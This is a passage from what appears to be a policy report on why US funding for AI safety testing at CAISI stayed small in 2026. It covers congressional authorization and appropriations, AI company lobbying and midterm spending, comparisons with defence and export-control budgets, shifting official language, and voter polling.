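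That argument also affects what the money would buy. In March, CAISI's chief of staff presented the centre's five priorities to NIST's advisers, according to slides from NIST (2026). The first was spreading AI through the American economy, and the second was encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control over AI systems was not on the list. NIST's budget plans do include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so a large part of the increase would count as AI safety spending, but probably not all of it.

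### Why the bill says $20 million

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to fund the centre. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The six-year total of $120 million is roughly what AISI spends in sixteen months. The annual amount is less than the White House requested in April.

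Obernolte himself wanted about $100 million, the figure in a wider draft AI law he had written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed that, so the two tried to pass parts of the draft as separate bills.

Reports differ on why $100 million didn't make it into H.R. 9363. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, blamed a House rule that, by its account, bars a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. It reported that CAISI's ceiling was $20 million and that the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. Roll Call and FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

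The official record supports Roll Call's and FedScoop's accounts. The House Science Committee met on 25 June to amend and vote on the bill. Its list of amendments shows that Obernolte's amendment 074, which would have raised the authorization to $100 million, was withdrawn. No rule prevented him from offering it.

The ceiling probably still mattered, since it would explain why the bill has exactly $20 million. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, said he supported a higher figure but that the committee should avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill", a worry that makes more sense if a higher figure would have blocked the bill later. Obernolte also doesn't seem to have been very unsure about the sum, because four weeks later he told a hearing that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Most likely, the ceiling made members unwilling to go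 above $20 million in June, and uncertainty about the right figure gave Obernolte an uncontroversial reason to wait.

Transformer's sources may also be right about other amendments, because the record doesn't include those that members were persuaded not to offer. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said at the same meeting that the majority had threatened to pull a different bill, on data centres, if she offered her amendment to it, and the record doesn't list that amendment.

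The committee was more willing to add to the centre's work than to its resources. By voice vote, members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessment of AI systems that do AI research on their own. Three amendments about resources were withdrawn: the $100 million, a proposal by Obernolte to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, and one by Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, on appropriations and repaying loans. The committee then approved the bill 29–0. Because no amendment about money came to a vote, we can't infer from the unanimous result how many members would support a much larger centre.

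Even a $100 million authorization would not have required appropriators to provide the money. An authorization might still help CAISI, because a centre with a basis in law is harder for an administration to close, and its supporters could cite the authorized sum each year when asking for funding.

### The bills of May and November

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and science on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). That was two months before the Hugging Face attack. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five draft spending bills on 12 November, and its draft for Commerce, Justice and science is dated the same day. By then all three incidents of 2026 were public. If alarm raises budgets, the Senate's draft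 should give CAISI more money than the House's bill does.

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The 2026 and requested figures for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

| | 2026, enacted | White House request, April | House bill, May | Senate draft, November |
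|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | up to 10 | 27–28 | no confirmed figure | no confirmed figure |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 | no confirmed figure |
| NIST in total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | about 1,100 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 235.0 | 450.0 | 450.0 | 414.2 |

The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, does not mention CAISI, and neither does the Senate Appropriations Committee's, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. These omissions are not evidence of a freeze or an increase, because a sum this small would appear in the longer statement that goes with each bill. The test can't be completed for CAISI itself without a confirmed figure from either chamber.

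The House bill has 14% less for NIST's laboratory programmes than Congress provided for 2026, and slightly less than the White House requested. Any increase for CAISI in that bill would therefore have to come out of other NIST research. The Senate draft gives NIST less in total than the House bill, which doesn't look like a surge in funding after the incidents. But the House total includes $275 million for members' own projects. Without them it would be about $1,025 million, so the Senate draft may provide more for NIST's laboratories, depending on how much of its own total is for such projects.

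Senate appropriators reacted more visibly to the danger in a different bill, their draft for the Treasury and other agencies. In the accompanying statement, they expressed concern that AI models could pose "systemic risks" by exploiting previously unknown software flaws at financial institutions, MeriTalk reports. They told the Treasury to brief lawmakers within 180 days. Asking for a briefing costs almost nothing, which fits the explanation that the problem lacks an agency or constituency of its own.

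Much of the Senate draft may also have been written before the incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The bill's first page has a June 2026 dateline with the day left blank (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), so staff apparently prepared it for a meeting that month. The draft is far from becoming law. As of mid-November, Susan Collins, the committee's chair, had not announced whether or when senators would debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

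In the meantime CAISI depends on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's funding until Congress passes new appropriations. Congress had passed no regular 2027 bill by 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The stopgap dates from 2 September and runs until 11 December. At $10 million a year, CAISI can spend about $2 million between 1 October and 11 December. Congress sometimes writes exceptions for particular programmes into a stopgap, but it seems to have made none for CAISI, which was still getting $10 million a year in November.

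Stopgap funding makes the test less clear because it repeats the previous year's figure whatever lawmakers think. CAISI would get $10 million this autumn whether every member of Congress wanted to triple its budget or none did. If Congress extends the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the figure will have lasted four years based on only two decisions. This supports the explanation that budgets are low because the problem is new, but not the hopeful version in which spending then rises by itself. Repeating last year's figure has little effect on a large, established programme, but it leaves CAISI with less than 40% of what the White House requested.

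### Larger sums in the same year

The Bureau of Industry and Security is in the same department as CAISI and is funded by the same bill. It licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips, and investigates companies that break the rules, particularly by selling to China. The White House asked to raise the bureau's budget by 91.5%. The House committee agreed to the full amount, and the Senate draft has $414.2 million, 76% more than in 2026. The increase in the Senate draft would pay for CAISI at its present size for almost eighteen years.

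The president's budget, the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, called the increase the largest in the bureau's history and tied part of it to the theft of American innovation "by malign actors". This is good evidence for the enemy explanation, because the department, bill and year are the same and the bureau's work is aimed at a named rival.

But some of the bureau's new money is for investigating whether imports threaten national security, which has more to do with trade policy. The administration also used the rivalry with China to justify CAISI's increase, and it requested a larger percentage increase for CAISI (about 150%, by NIST's count) than for the bureau. The dollar increases differ so much mainly because the bureau started from $235 million and CAISI from about $10 million. Fear of China may explain why both requests went up,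 but not why the bureau is so much larger than CAISI. The bureau is larger partly because it has legal powers and enforcement officers, so its work expands whenever the government tightens the rules.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a better test of whether money goes to building and using AI instead of making it safe. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and the government's supercomputers. The Senate draft for the department would allow up to about $467.8 million for related work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is about 47 times CAISI's maximum, a gap of the kind the race explanation predicts.

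Even so, both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, although it was a presidential priority in the race with China. The draft still has hundreds of millions of dollars for work in existing offices. Appropriators seem to find it easier to add to an established office than to build up a new one, and CAISI has only a small base to add to.

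The mission also has full-time advocates. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, told FedScoop, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress". He has spent months giving demonstrations and technical help to the committees that decide his budget. About 70 organizations have joined the mission's consortium, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. For much of that time, CAISI had no permanent director to make its case.

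The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a much older NIST programme, shows how local beneficiaries can protect a budget. It is a national network of centres that help small manufacturers improve their production. The White House wanted to end it, but the House committee restored all of its $175 million, more than seventeen times CAISI's maximum, in the same bill that cut NIST's laboratories. Small manufacturers in many congressional districts would notice if their centre closed, but few voters or companies would notice if CAISI tested fewer models.

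### A centre without a settled home

CAISI's position in government is weak. Its parent agency has a different mission, and the centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026.

In April, the same month as the request for more money, the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News.

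The Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The administration's own budget request had included $5 million for researching and publishing such assessments. Withholding the assessments weakens the case for more funding, because they are the clearest evidence appropriators and the public have of what the money buys.

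CAISI had little say in the year's largest decisions about AI models. Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and CAISI apparently tested one of them only days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between officials and business leaders close to the president. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security advised on Mythos. Fall, then CAISI's director, took part in technical meetings but was not on the published list of officials advising on the model. Companies must comply with export controls but can ignore CAISI's findings.

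By November officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Some critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports the hopeful view, but AISI's closeness to the prime minister came with a large budget and a clear assignment, and CAISI has neither. CAISI's arrangement with the White House is also informal and could easily end.

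It is also unclear how the centre will fit with the Super Intelligence Force. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, but it didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. The force could become a powerful sponsor for the centre, or it could take over advising the president and leave the centre with only technical work.

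Some members of Congress want to move CAISI. H.R. 9363 would require a study of whether it should become a separate office or agency within the Commerce Department. Two sources told Transformer that some lawmakers have also considered the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the State Department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

The Energy Department has supercomputers, experience with national security work and agreements with AI companies, so it could make testing easier. But a $10 million centre would be tiny there too, next to the Genesis Mission, which exists to expand the use of AI. The Pentagon gets money more easily than any other part of government, but a centre there would probably concentrate on hostile states and military uses, and less on systems that go wrong without anyone intending harm. Moving the centre wouldn't guarantee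 it more staff either, as NASA's thinly staffed planetary defence office shows. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, have it license independent auditors of AI models, and authorize $100 million.

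## Who asks for the money, and what officials say

CAISI's budget stayed flat in a year when AI companies and their founders spent record sums on American politics. Some of those companies, along with campaigners and think tanks, asked Congress to strengthen the centre. But most of the political spending went toward the debate over AI rules, while requests for testing money came mainly in letters and policy papers, which cost little to write.

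### Lobbying in Washington

American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record, and together they total $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, gives about $7.5 million for the same companies and quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't obviously explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher than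 the total in the filings.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying, led by Meta with $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But the newcomers' spending is growing quickly. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of the year (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*). Together with Nvidia, which spent $6.04 million, they spent about $15.4 million in the first nine months of the year, while CAISI gets $10 million for a full year.

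It is harder to tell what the companies wanted, because a topic in a filing doesn't show which side the company took, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Anthropic listed, among other topics, a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity costs they cause, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. CAISI's budget is on neither list, though OpenAI's talks about testing may have included it.

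AI companies lobby for public money, but mostly for building and buying AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation. In a submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) asked the government to invest in manufacturing, make it easier to build power plants, pay for worker training, and use more AI in federal agencies. In a later letter, Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, urged Congress and the administration to fix a "strategic compute shortage". Dozens of young companies that sell AI to the military spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026).

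### The midterm elections

Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, dominated AI spending in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First started some months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

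The figures for the two large networks come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The figures for the two smaller groups combine White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) with UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and cover only the races they describe.

| Group | What it wanted | Spending | Results |
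|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 won, with two races undecided |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Promotion of AI; warned voters about left-wing regulators | About $2 million on four Senate races | All four candidates lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | About $1.9 million on three House races | All three candidates it opposed lost |

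Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is not evidence of greater influence. White calls backing such candidates a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill cheaply and makes a group look powerful. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

They spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York City. Public First backed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, with $15 million, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

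The general election went better for advocates of regulation. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. In South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, Senator Darline Graham lost despite support from Leading the Future and a committee close to it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts that support at $4.8 million, and other accounts go as low as $4.1 million. White found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But cryptocurrency groups spent most of the money behind losing candidates, including over $64 million in Ohio, and 2026 was a strong year for Democrats everywhere. The results are therefore weak evidence of what AI money can do in an ordinary year.

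The two networks' main dispute was whether one federal AI law should override state laws. Their combined $117 million would have funded CAISI for almost twelve years, but the accounts of the campaign don't mention CAISI's budget. We also can't infer a lawmaker's view of that budget from his or her backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

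Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong for the two AI networks, since Public First outspent its rival, but it may be closer to the truth for tech donors in general. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, though neither sum was only about AI.

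Public First's spending also counts against the prediction, drawn from Olson's theory, that safety would attract very little organized money. One possible explanation is that a cause with millions of beneficiaries can overcome Olson's problem if a few of them are rich and care enough to pay for everyone. Another is that Anthropic may gain from rules that its competitors would find harder to follow. Either way, the movement depends on a small number of donors, many of them linked to one AI company, who chose to spend on elections and regulation.

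### Who has asked for safety money

The most persistent requests for CAISI money come from a coalition that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, helps to organize. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, so he has been close to both the campaign money and the budget letters. In April 2024, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities, including the software trade association BSA, asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request for fiscal 2025 in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Congress never finished a budget for that year.

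Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University, FAR.AI and ForHumanity signed the letter for fiscal 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches weaknesses in AI systems, and ForHumanity writes criteria for auditing them. Carnegie Mellon, FAR.AI and ForHumanity signed again for fiscal 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. These organisations are about the closest thing CAISI has to a contractor lobby. FAR.AI and ForHumanity would probably benefit from a larger public testing programme, but they are small, and nothing suggests that a member of Congress would fear losing votes by disappointing them.

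OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI several times. In June 2026 its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed making CAISI the federal government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* gives as a practical reason that testing for national security threats takes expertise and access that no state has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then spent a week in Washington asking lawmakers to spend more on testing and not to require companies to get approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

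OpenAI's requests for CAISI funding and for lighter rules are connected. A well-funded CAISI would give the company a single federal partner, and could help it argue that Congress doesn't need to create a licensing system or that states don't need to run their own tests. The funding request may still be sincere. But OpenAI, CAISI's most powerful corporate supporter, wants a centre that tests models without the power to stop them, and a budget increase won on those terms might make it harder to give the centre legal powers later.

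Some support comes from the political right. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus and needs more capacity. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, signed the fiscal 2026 letter. Funding for testing has supporters who disagree about regulation, which is unusual in AI policy, but none of them has made it a priority.

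Groups alarmed by the Hugging Face attack asked mainly for things other than safety funding. Within three weeks, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation and binding federal oversight. That is a sensible priority for a consumer group, since a bigger budget would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything. But the people most ready to use the moment were not asking for money, which helps explain why an incident can lead to hearings without new funding.

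In Britain, the industry association techUK asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the October Budget, and later called the £120 million a "welcome win" that would give Britain credibility and technical influence. It had also asked for tax support for small firms that adopt AI and for companies that invest in open-source AI, and got neither. Its members sell technology to the government and to companies that worry about AI security, so they have commercial reasons to want a respected testing body. This may be why techUK lobbies for the public tester, while American trade groups are mostly interested in what CAISI could replace.

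### What defence contractors have that testers lack

*The Iron Triangle* (1981), Gordon Adams's study of eight large defence contractors, gives the standard account of how a spending constituency works. The triangle consists of the Pentagon, the congressional committees that control its budget, and the companies. Officials award contracts, committee members provide the money, and companies provide campaign donations and jobs in members' districts. Experienced staff move between all three. Contractors can strengthen the arrangement by spreading their suppliers across many states. Rockwell's B-1 bomber had suppliers in nearly every state, and after President Carter cancelled production in 1977, its supporters kept development going until President Reagan revived the aircraft in 1981.

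Later research supports a weaker version of this story. Richard Fleisher found in 1985 that senators' ideology predicted their votes on the B-1 better than the money their states stood to gain. Kenneth Mayer concluded in 1991 that subcontracts mostly go where the industry already is, and found little sign that companies spread them around to win votes. Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist found that places with defence work get seats on the defence committees, and that those seats bring more defence work. In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe found the strongest support for military spending in districts whose economies depend on it, often rural ones with few other large employers. So the number of districts with some defence work probably matters less than how heavily some of them depend on it.

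AI testing is unlikely to create that kind of dependence. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and spread it evenly over all 435 House districts, each would get about $230,000, roughly enough to employ one engineer. In practice the money would go to a few cities, where skilled AI engineers could probably find other jobs quickly. General research funding has broader support. In the Business for Federal Research Funding Coalition's *Prioritizing American Innovation in Stopgap Funding Legislation* (2026), 88 state and local chambers of commerce and business groups urged House appropriators to protect research in the stopgap bill. Such a campaign would help CAISI only as a tiny part of the research budget, and protecting current funding would leave it at $10 million.

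A testing industry might still grow out of audits paid for by AI companies. The White House pact of September commits six large companies to external audits, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft law would license independent auditors. Auditors would then have wealthy customers, but firms that live on fees from AI companies would have reason to lobby for compulsory audits, not for a bigger public budget. To create a lobby for public spending like the defence industry's, the government itself would need to buy testing, as it bought vaccines through BioShield. In a small step in this direction, a British scheme that pays firms to develop solutions to government problems now covers AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. The British government's wider plan for such checks still has no dedicated funding, according to techUK, which is helping to deliver it.

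A dependent industry would also bring a risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with. One possible result is wasted money. If contractors captured a $100 million testing budget and 40% of it went on tests nobody needed, the remaining $60 million would still be six times what CAISI gets now, so at this scale waste is a weak reason to keep the budget small. Waste would matter more in a budget of billions, the size Mueller had in mind when he complained about counter-terrorism spending.

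Testing could do harm if testers are reluctant to report bad news, because hospitals, banks and other governments may rely on a clean report and take fewer precautions than they would with no report. Even honest testers would be under pressure, because AI companies decide whether to show them unreleased models. Public funding would end testers' dependence on companies for money, but not for access. A legal right of access, which the EU has for the most capable models, would solve the access problem, but it is a form of regulation, which OpenAI and others would want to limit. The easiest way to build political support for testing money is therefore likely to produce testers with little independence.

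### From "safety" to "security"

Official language about AI changed sharply between 2023 and 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traced the change through documents of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The G7 took up AI in earnest in 2016 and at first dealt mainly with its economic benefits. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it asked developers in a code of conduct to invest in safety research and check whether models could copy themselves. The leaders' 2025 statement, on "AI for Prosperity", doesn't contain the word "safety". The main problems it raises are strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology.

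Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". The British institute also said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, with a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It was renamed again in 2026, with a name that refers to "super intelligence", and Trump signed an executive order that year renaming AI.

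Competition with China was only one reason for the change. Kraus notes that France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, before Trump's return to office. France had proposed such rules itself eighteen months earlier. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. In the US, the word "safety" had also become partisan, which gave officials who wanted money for testing a reason to avoid it. Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that amounted to censorship about race and gender.

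AISI's funding kept rising after it dropped "safety" from its name, and the administration that removed the word from CAISI's name later asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget, although speeches in both countries had suggested cuts. The new names may have helped, because "security" suggests an enemy, which makes it easier to ask for money. The drawback is a narrower mission. AISI still studies loss of control, but CAISI's chief of staff left it off the list of priorities.

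### African governments and the fear of missing out

The language of catching up is also common in countries with no leading AI company. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also studied the AI strategies of thirteen countries (twelve according to the introduction) and the African Union. The collection was too small and varied for reliable analysis by computer, so they read every document in full and graded it by hand. They graded the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the plans were.

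All fourteen strategies got a "high" grade for emphasis on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's got a high grade for attention to safety, with six in the middle and six low. Governments that discussed safety mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and rarely mentioned the dangers of very capable systems. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up the general mood: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

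This complicates the race explanation, which predicted that countries without a leading AI company would spend more on safety because they have no champion to protect. African governments have no such company, but they fear being left behind as users of AI, and that fear seems to lower the priority of safety just as much. Poverty is another possible explanation, since a government that can't supply reliable electricity has more urgent uses for its money. Iluobe and Selvan think poverty is only part of the answer, because disinformation and surveillance already do harm in Africa.

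The study can't settle which explanation is better, because it measures what governments publish and not what they spend. According to the study, strategies tend to promise more than governments can deliver. It left out some material because of translation problems, and it describes no check on whether another reader would have given the same grades. The grades also depend on the kind of document. Ethiopia's strategy got "medium to high" for safety, while its speeches got "low".

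### Is competition a reason not to spend?

Officials and lobbyists who cite competition nearly always do so to argue against regulation. Vance warned in Paris that restrictions would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market campaign group, asked Congress to temporarily suspend state AI laws so that the US would stay ahead in AI, and stressed that existing federal agencies would keep working. France made a similar argument for protecting Mistral, and none of the three arguments concerned the cost of a testing centre.

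When competition comes up in arguments about money, it is usually given as a reason to spend. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that giving CAISI a central role would extend America's lead, because the centre could review models quickly under a clear process. Carson (2026) supported the White House's request for more export-control money, arguing that it would protect American technology from rivals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove "onerous regulation" but also told agencies to invest in evaluating models and in research on controlling them. Obernolte also wants fewer state rules and a larger CAISI, and the president's science adviser has backed more resources for the centre.

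This evidence makes it unlikely that officials keep CAISI small on purpose to win a race. The record can't rule it out, though, because officials have to justify a new rule or a cut but not an unchanged budget. If some appropriators privately thought that testing slowed American companies down, they could leave the figure alone without saying why, and the record would look the same as if they were indifferent.

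Fear of falling behind may also limit safety spending by directing money elsewhere. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy 2026) describes a loop in which insecurity leads a government to support its AI industry, the industry becomes more capable, and other governments feel less secure and do the same. Reddy also thinks that lobbying grows with investment and weakens the public pressure that might slow the loop. He diagrams these causes but doesn't test them, though his argument fits the contrast between CAISI and the Energy Department's much larger Genesis Mission. On this view, the race draws attention away from safety without cutting its budget, because ambitious officials want to run projects that build AI.

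Fox (2025) argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that governments unwilling to regulate AI could still fund research on keeping powerful AI under control, since it would be cheap, fairly non-partisan and possible without much public support. He estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on such research, and calculated that spending would rise almost tenfold if eleven countries with AI safety institutes contributed 1% of their public research budgets. No increase on that scale has followed. This suggests that resistance to regulation isn't the main obstacle, and that a proposal without opponents can still fail if it has no powerful advocates.

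### What public statements reveal about motives

Public statements are weak evidence of motives, partly because people choose arguments to suit their audience. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises advocates to find proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve goals officials already have, provided the overlap is real. One of her examples is testing centres, which also help a government follow the technology and defend itself. If officials think the same way, a budget request that stresses "dominance" could come as easily from someone who mainly worries about loss of control as from someone who wants dominance. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders may also have avoided the subject of safety to keep on good terms with Trump. If so, the G7's language in 2025 reflects what Washington wanted to hear more than what the other six governments believed.

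Actions that require governments to give something up are better evidence. For example, Britain decided to give AISI more money just after the September dispute over access. The Trump administration also banned publication of the assessments it had asked Congress to fund, which suggests that it wants the information but not the publicity.

The same caution applies to companies. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Leading the Future was still campaigning for light rules with the $25 million that OpenAI's president had already given it. His donation was personal, and companies can change their minds after an accident like July's. But a member of Congress would have had good reason to be unsure what OpenAI would do if a strict bill came to a vote.

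## What voters and officials think

If AI safety budgets are small because voters pay little attention to the issue, polls should show that many people worry about AI but few consider it a top issue. Both are true of American voters in 2026, but the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

### Concern and salience

Most Americans who voted in the November 2026 midterms thought AI does more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites an earlier poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. These answers cover every kind of worry, including jobs and electricity bills, so they don't show how many people fear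 a catastrophe.

Salience is much lower. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026), and sorts their open-ended answers into categories. No category is specifically for AI, and the closest, "advancement of computers/technology", never got more than 1% between April and October 2026 (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

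Few voters choose AI as the top issue even when pollsters give them a list, which would remind anyone who cares about AI but might not think of it unprompted. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of likely voters chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose it as the country's biggest issue and another 3% as the second biggest, which put it level with taxes and drug abuse. Navigator is a progressive project and Echelon's founders are Republican pollsters, so political slant probably doesn't explain the low figures.

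| Poll | Who ran it | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Gallup | 1–19 July | US adults | Most important problem, open answer | Computers or technology: under 0.5% |
| Gallup | Gallup | October | US adults | Same | Computers or technology: 1% |
| Navigator Research | Progressive polling project | 5–14 May | 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts | Top priority for Congress, from a list | AI: 1% |
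| Echelon Insights | Polling firm | June | Voters | Biggest and second biggest issue, from a list of 16 | AI: 1% first, 4% first or second |
| Exit poll | SSRS, for a group of media companies | November | Midterm voters | How much data centres affected their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) attributes the exit poll figures in the last row to NBC. NBC, CBS and CNN each published results, but *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the polling firm SSRS conducted the exit poll for a group of media organizations. The three networks were therefore probably reporting the same survey, so their agreement is not extra confirmation.

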